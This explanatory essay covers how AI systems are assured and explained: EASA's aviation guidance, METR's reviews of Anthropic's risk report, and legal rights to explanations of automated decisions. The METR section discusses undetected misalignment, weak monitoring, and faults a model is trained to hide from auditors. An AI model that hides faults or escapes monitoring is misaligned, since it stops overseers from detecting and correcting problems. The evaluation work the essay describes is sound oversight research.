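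1. Define the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and separately those that the machine-learning part must handle, such as types of runway, weather, light and angle of approach.
2. Turn the system's task into requirements for that part, such as a maximum error in the runway's position.
3. Collect and label images, and check that they are correct and represent the defined conditions.
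4. Choose and document the type of model and the training method, then train the model.
5. Test the trained model on images that it has not seen, including disturbed ones.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
7. Have someone independent verify the work on the data and the training, then check the requirements and test the part within the whole system.

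A diagram of these steps resembles a W. It adds a loop for training to the usual V-shaped process, in which engineers design a system on the way down and test it on the way up. The conditions for the model can be broader than those for the aircraft. For example, engineers might include heavier rain than the pilot is allowed to land in, so that the model is reliable up to that limit.

EASA also separates two kinds of explainability by who needs the explanation. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want detailed information about how the model works, where it fails and whether it is biased. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need something they can understand and use in the time available. A pilot on final approach might need only a warning that the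 camera can't see the runway clearly, while an investigator would want the recorded images and the model's outputs. EASA's framework therefore includes data recording, both to monitor safety in service and to support investigations. A bank could divide its duties in the same way, but it would need a third kind of explanation for loan applicants, who neither operate the system nor investigate it.

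### Objectives that engineers may be unable to meet

In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, de Grancey and colleagues (2024) tested whether engineers could follow the guidance in an easy case. They trained a neural network to imitate a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field, where engineers can calculate the correct output for any input, which they can't do for runway images. Even so, the researchers ran into ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) is more critical, arguing that engineers can verify some objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

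One difficult objective asks for generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. A textbook bound illustrates the problem. If b bits are enough to describe any model that the training could have produced, and n is the number of independent training examples, then with 95% confidence the error rate on new data exceeds the training error by at most

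√[ (b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n ]

A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has b = 320,000. With a million training images, the formula gives 0.33. This guarantees that the network's error rate will be at most 33 percentage points higher than in training, which is too weak to be useful for landing an aircraft. More refined bounds exist, but for large networks they are often still far too loose. Testing the network on a million new images without an error would rule out failure rates above about three in a million, but only for conditions like those in the images.

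It is also hard to show that the images represent real conditions. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, an EASA-initiated research project found that engineers would need to know the exact extent and distribution of certain phenomena. For the runway camera, that might mean knowing how often low sun, wet tarmac and a dirty lens occur together, and the rarest combinations may be the dangerous ones.

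These are failures of principle, at least for now, and EASA responds by restricting what the technology may do. Aviation grades components by how serious a failure would be. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially exclude models trained on labelled examples from the two most critical grades for aircraft systems, and limit models trained on unlabelled data to a much less critical grade. It also plans for residual risk in case nobody can explain how a model works well enough to meet every objective. Few other regimes link what a system may do so directly to how much its makers can prove about it.

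EASA's rules on AI are unfinished. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. The second is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the framework to reinforcement learning, logic-based AI, and systems that operate with a person far away or absent. In September, EASA (2026) still described the draft as a step towards future rulemaking.

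In February 2026, Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems, and that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. Industry groups are writing a standard, which they expected to publish in 2026. Aviation is therefore good evidence of what a serious inspection of design and data would involve, but not yet of whether such an inspection makes AI safer in service.

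### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No regulator has comparable plans for approving the most capable general-purpose models. Outside evaluators examine these models mostly because the developers have agreed to let them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The argument consists of claims that a reviewer can assess one by one, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults.

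Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

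Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

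Anthropic could address part of their criticism by granting access. The rest would remain, because investigators often miss a fault that someone has trained a model to hide, as the auditing games showed, and more documents would not give them a reliable test for it.

Withheld material also mattered in the part of the report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section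 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for some evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

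Under the announced terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first large assessment from inside an AI company shows how much redaction can still matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

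For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

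This differs from METR's experience earlier in the year, when it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A report can therefore be redacted without losing important evidence, though evidence about the speed of research may be more valuable to competitors than evidence about safety.

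Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes it more likely that a mistake by one will be noticed, provided that they examine some of the same things. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

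Any review also goes out of date quickly because developers keep replacing their models. METR's reviews of the models Anthropic had in mid-July appeared in late October and early November, and Anthropic had released newer models by the end of November.

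## Court cases and legal duties to explain

METR can examine Anthropic's models only because Anthropic has agreed. A court, however, can order a company to disclose information it would rather keep secret, and a law can require a lender to give reasons to every applicant it refuses. Even so, judges have had to rule on systems they could not inspect.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

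Credit agencies could avoid these rules because they only calculate scores, and banks decide what to do with them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret.

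According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the ruling means that the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. The ruling left open what the explanation must contain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

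In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to her. The company had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything further.

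In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused on the ground that the company had met its duty, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK then sued, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the company owed her at least four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
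- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

There was good reason to check, because the information the company gave CK showed very good credit, while the actual profiling classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal, but she could not have seen this from a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

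In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data it used and contest the result. This duty applies however complex the system is, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

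They suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation, close to a counterfactual one, that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard, because they make faithfulness a legal requirement. A company that relies on LIME should therefore have to show that LIME's formula matches the model in the case being explained.

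The court also rejected Austria's general rule that people have no right of access if access would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. In a disputed case, the right to an explanation can therefore lead to a small audit, in which someone independent compares the explanation with confidential records. The quality of that audit depends on whether the authority or court has the expertise to understand the records.

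### Two courts that could not see the model

In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to combine government records and flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. Civil society organisations had challenged the legislation behind SyRI rather than any particular person's flag. The State refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The two sides disagreed on whether SyRI was a self-learning system or just compared files, and the court said it couldn't tell who was right.

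The judges could examine the legislation and the kinds of data it allowed, and they knew that the authorities had used SyRI in deprived neighbourhoods. They found that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Without insight into the model, or another legal safeguard to compensate, nobody could check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated.

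The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar lack of information in *State v. Loomis* (2016) and reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judges knew how COMPAS calculated the score.

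The court held that the sentence didn't violate Loomis's right to due process. He had seen the score and could check the answers and criminal records behind it, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that reports containing one must include warnings that the scoring method is secret and that studies suggest such scores may overrate the risk of minority offenders. Unlike the message about the odd apartment in the pricing experiments, these warnings are the same for every defendant, so judges can't use them to identify which scores to distrust.

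The courts differed mainly over which side secrecy should disadvantage. The missing evidence counted against the Dutch State because it had to justify its intrusion into private life under the European Convention, and against Loomis because he had to show that the procedure was unfair to him. An explanation of his score would have helped Loomis argue about his own risk, but not about bias against a group.

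### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not specific enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

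The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty to give reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't just pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist. The bureau can withdraw these statements because they are guidance, but the duty is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it. In November 2025 the bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B but did not propose changing this duty.

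Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. For systems that award points, its commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented example:

| | Income | Credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average for people who just passed | 15 | 22 |
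| Average for all applicants | 12 | 26 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income when compared with people who just passed, but the main reason is the credit record when compared with all applicants. A notice giving either reason would be lawful and true, but the applicant would look for errors in different places depending on which one they received. SHAP has the same problem because its explanations also depend on the choice of baseline.

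According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" can't verify the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. A separate American law partly solves the first problem by letting her get a free copy of any credit report the refusal relied on and dispute mistakes in it. She still can't make the comparison, because the law doesn't give her access to other people's files.

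### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for process and for individual decisions. Its main process duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

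| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | Suitable data, with checks on their origin, labelling, gaps and possible biases | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Documents that let authorities assess whether the system complies | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of the system's operation | 2 December 2027 |
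| Article 86, individual explanation | An explanation for the affected person | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit and employment. The process duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* even covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. An auditor could use it to ask why an employer treats a credit score as a sign of trustworthiness, one of Vredenburgh's examples. But these articles don't entitle the job applicant to see the answer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* says the documents are for national authorities and the bodies that certify systems. Some companies may also provide less detail, because the 2026 changes extended a simplified form of documentation to firms with up to 749 employees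 and a turnover of at most €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants these explanations to include the specific data and how the system used them. The article's wording is less specific, so a bank might argue that it can comply without explaining the model's output.

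Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. If a system refuses a loan by itself, the applicant can use the GDPR. Article 86 therefore matters most when an employee makes the decision based on the system's output, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such decisions.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 changes did not postpone it, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Another clause exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86, so a lender could keep using an old model without having to explain its decisions under that article. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August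 2030.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

An explanation can help a refused applicant see what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse, or contest the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting aims to alter a past decision. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with collateral" is useful for recourse but doesn't suggest that the lender made a mistake.

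Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would show a mistake by the lender's own standards. They distinguish between three versions of a decision:

| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Correct in outcome | the applicant will repay |
| Correct on the evidence | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here x stands for the applicant's true details and x̃ for the details on file. The real chance of repayment given those details is p, the model's estimate is p̂, and the lender's threshold is τ, say 80%. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs evidence that the actual decision differs from one of the correct decisions.

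Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations fall short of this even if the applicant has sound intuitions about lending. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model refuses an applicant earning £29,900 but would approve one earning £30,000. If such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the estimated chance of repayment, which makes little sense. The model must be wrong about some similar applications, but if it estimates 60% for the smaller loan and 62% for the larger one, correcting the error might not bring either estimate above 80%.

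They reach the same conclusion about anchors, which are rules under which the model nearly always gives the applicant's result. They argue, without proving a theorem, that a counterfactual version of SHAP would do even worse, because it relies heavily on the model's output for people unlike the applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence instead. The most straightforward is an incorrect detail on file, such as a bad record that belongs to someone with the same name. If the model approves the loan after the lender corrects the error, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To show this, the applicant needs to see the data and rerun the model, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs. An explanation can still help by showing which of hundreds of details to check first.

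Another kind is new evidence that the model didn't consider. If a detector flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, ideal decisions based on more information are wrong no more often than ideal decisions based on less. However, the theorem assumes that the decision-maker has the extra information about everyone and interprets it perfectly. Applicants will send only what helps them, so an employee has to judge how much weight to give it.

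The last kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 70 versions refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a randomly chosen version has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. But this doesn't mean that the actual refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, and most versions agree with it. The evidence that the refusal was wrong would be much stronger if 95 versions approved and the lender was using one of the other five.

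Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to such evidence under the GDPR, and that lenders shouldn't be able to satisfy the right to contest a decision with standard explanations alone. The CJEU has not gone that far. It suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. If so, a lender could meet its duty to explain without giving the applicant grounds to have the decision reversed.

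They deliberately limit their proofs to mistakes in prediction and leave out ethical objections. A counterfactual can be much stronger evidence of discrimination than of a mistaken prediction. If changing only a loan applicant's sex turns a refusal into an approval, she doesn't have to prove that she would repay, because her complaint is that the lender used her sex in the decision. But she would need a truthful counterfactual about that feature, which a lender is unlikely to volunteer.

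### How human officials give reasons

One reply is that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. In 2018 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that we accept reasons from human decision-makers without asking what happened in their brains, and should expect the same kind of reasons from AI. But the reasons people give can also fail to reflect what caused their decisions. In a study described in a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

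Courts can review officials' decisions without knowing what the officials were thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that judges should not probe how an official had reached a decision. Courts usually ask whether the stated reasons are lawful and whether the evidence supports them. When the government wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, it said it needed the data to enforce voting rights. In 2019, the Supreme Court compared this reason with the records of how officials had made the decision and rejected it as contrived.

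An explanation can be useful without describing every calculation, but an official's reason also has consequences for the official's organisation. If a loan officer refuses someone because of a bad record, the bank has to defend that reason, and the applicant can ask whether the record is accurate and whether the bank approved others with the same record. A SHAP value creates no such obligation until the lender adopts it as its reason. The law could require the lender to do so by treating the explanation in a refusal letter as the lender's own statement and penalising the lender if its records contradict it.

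A lender can also run a model again on the same loan application with a different surname and see within seconds whether the decision changes. A loan officer can't forget an application and decide it afresh, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about a model's decisions than about a loan officer's.
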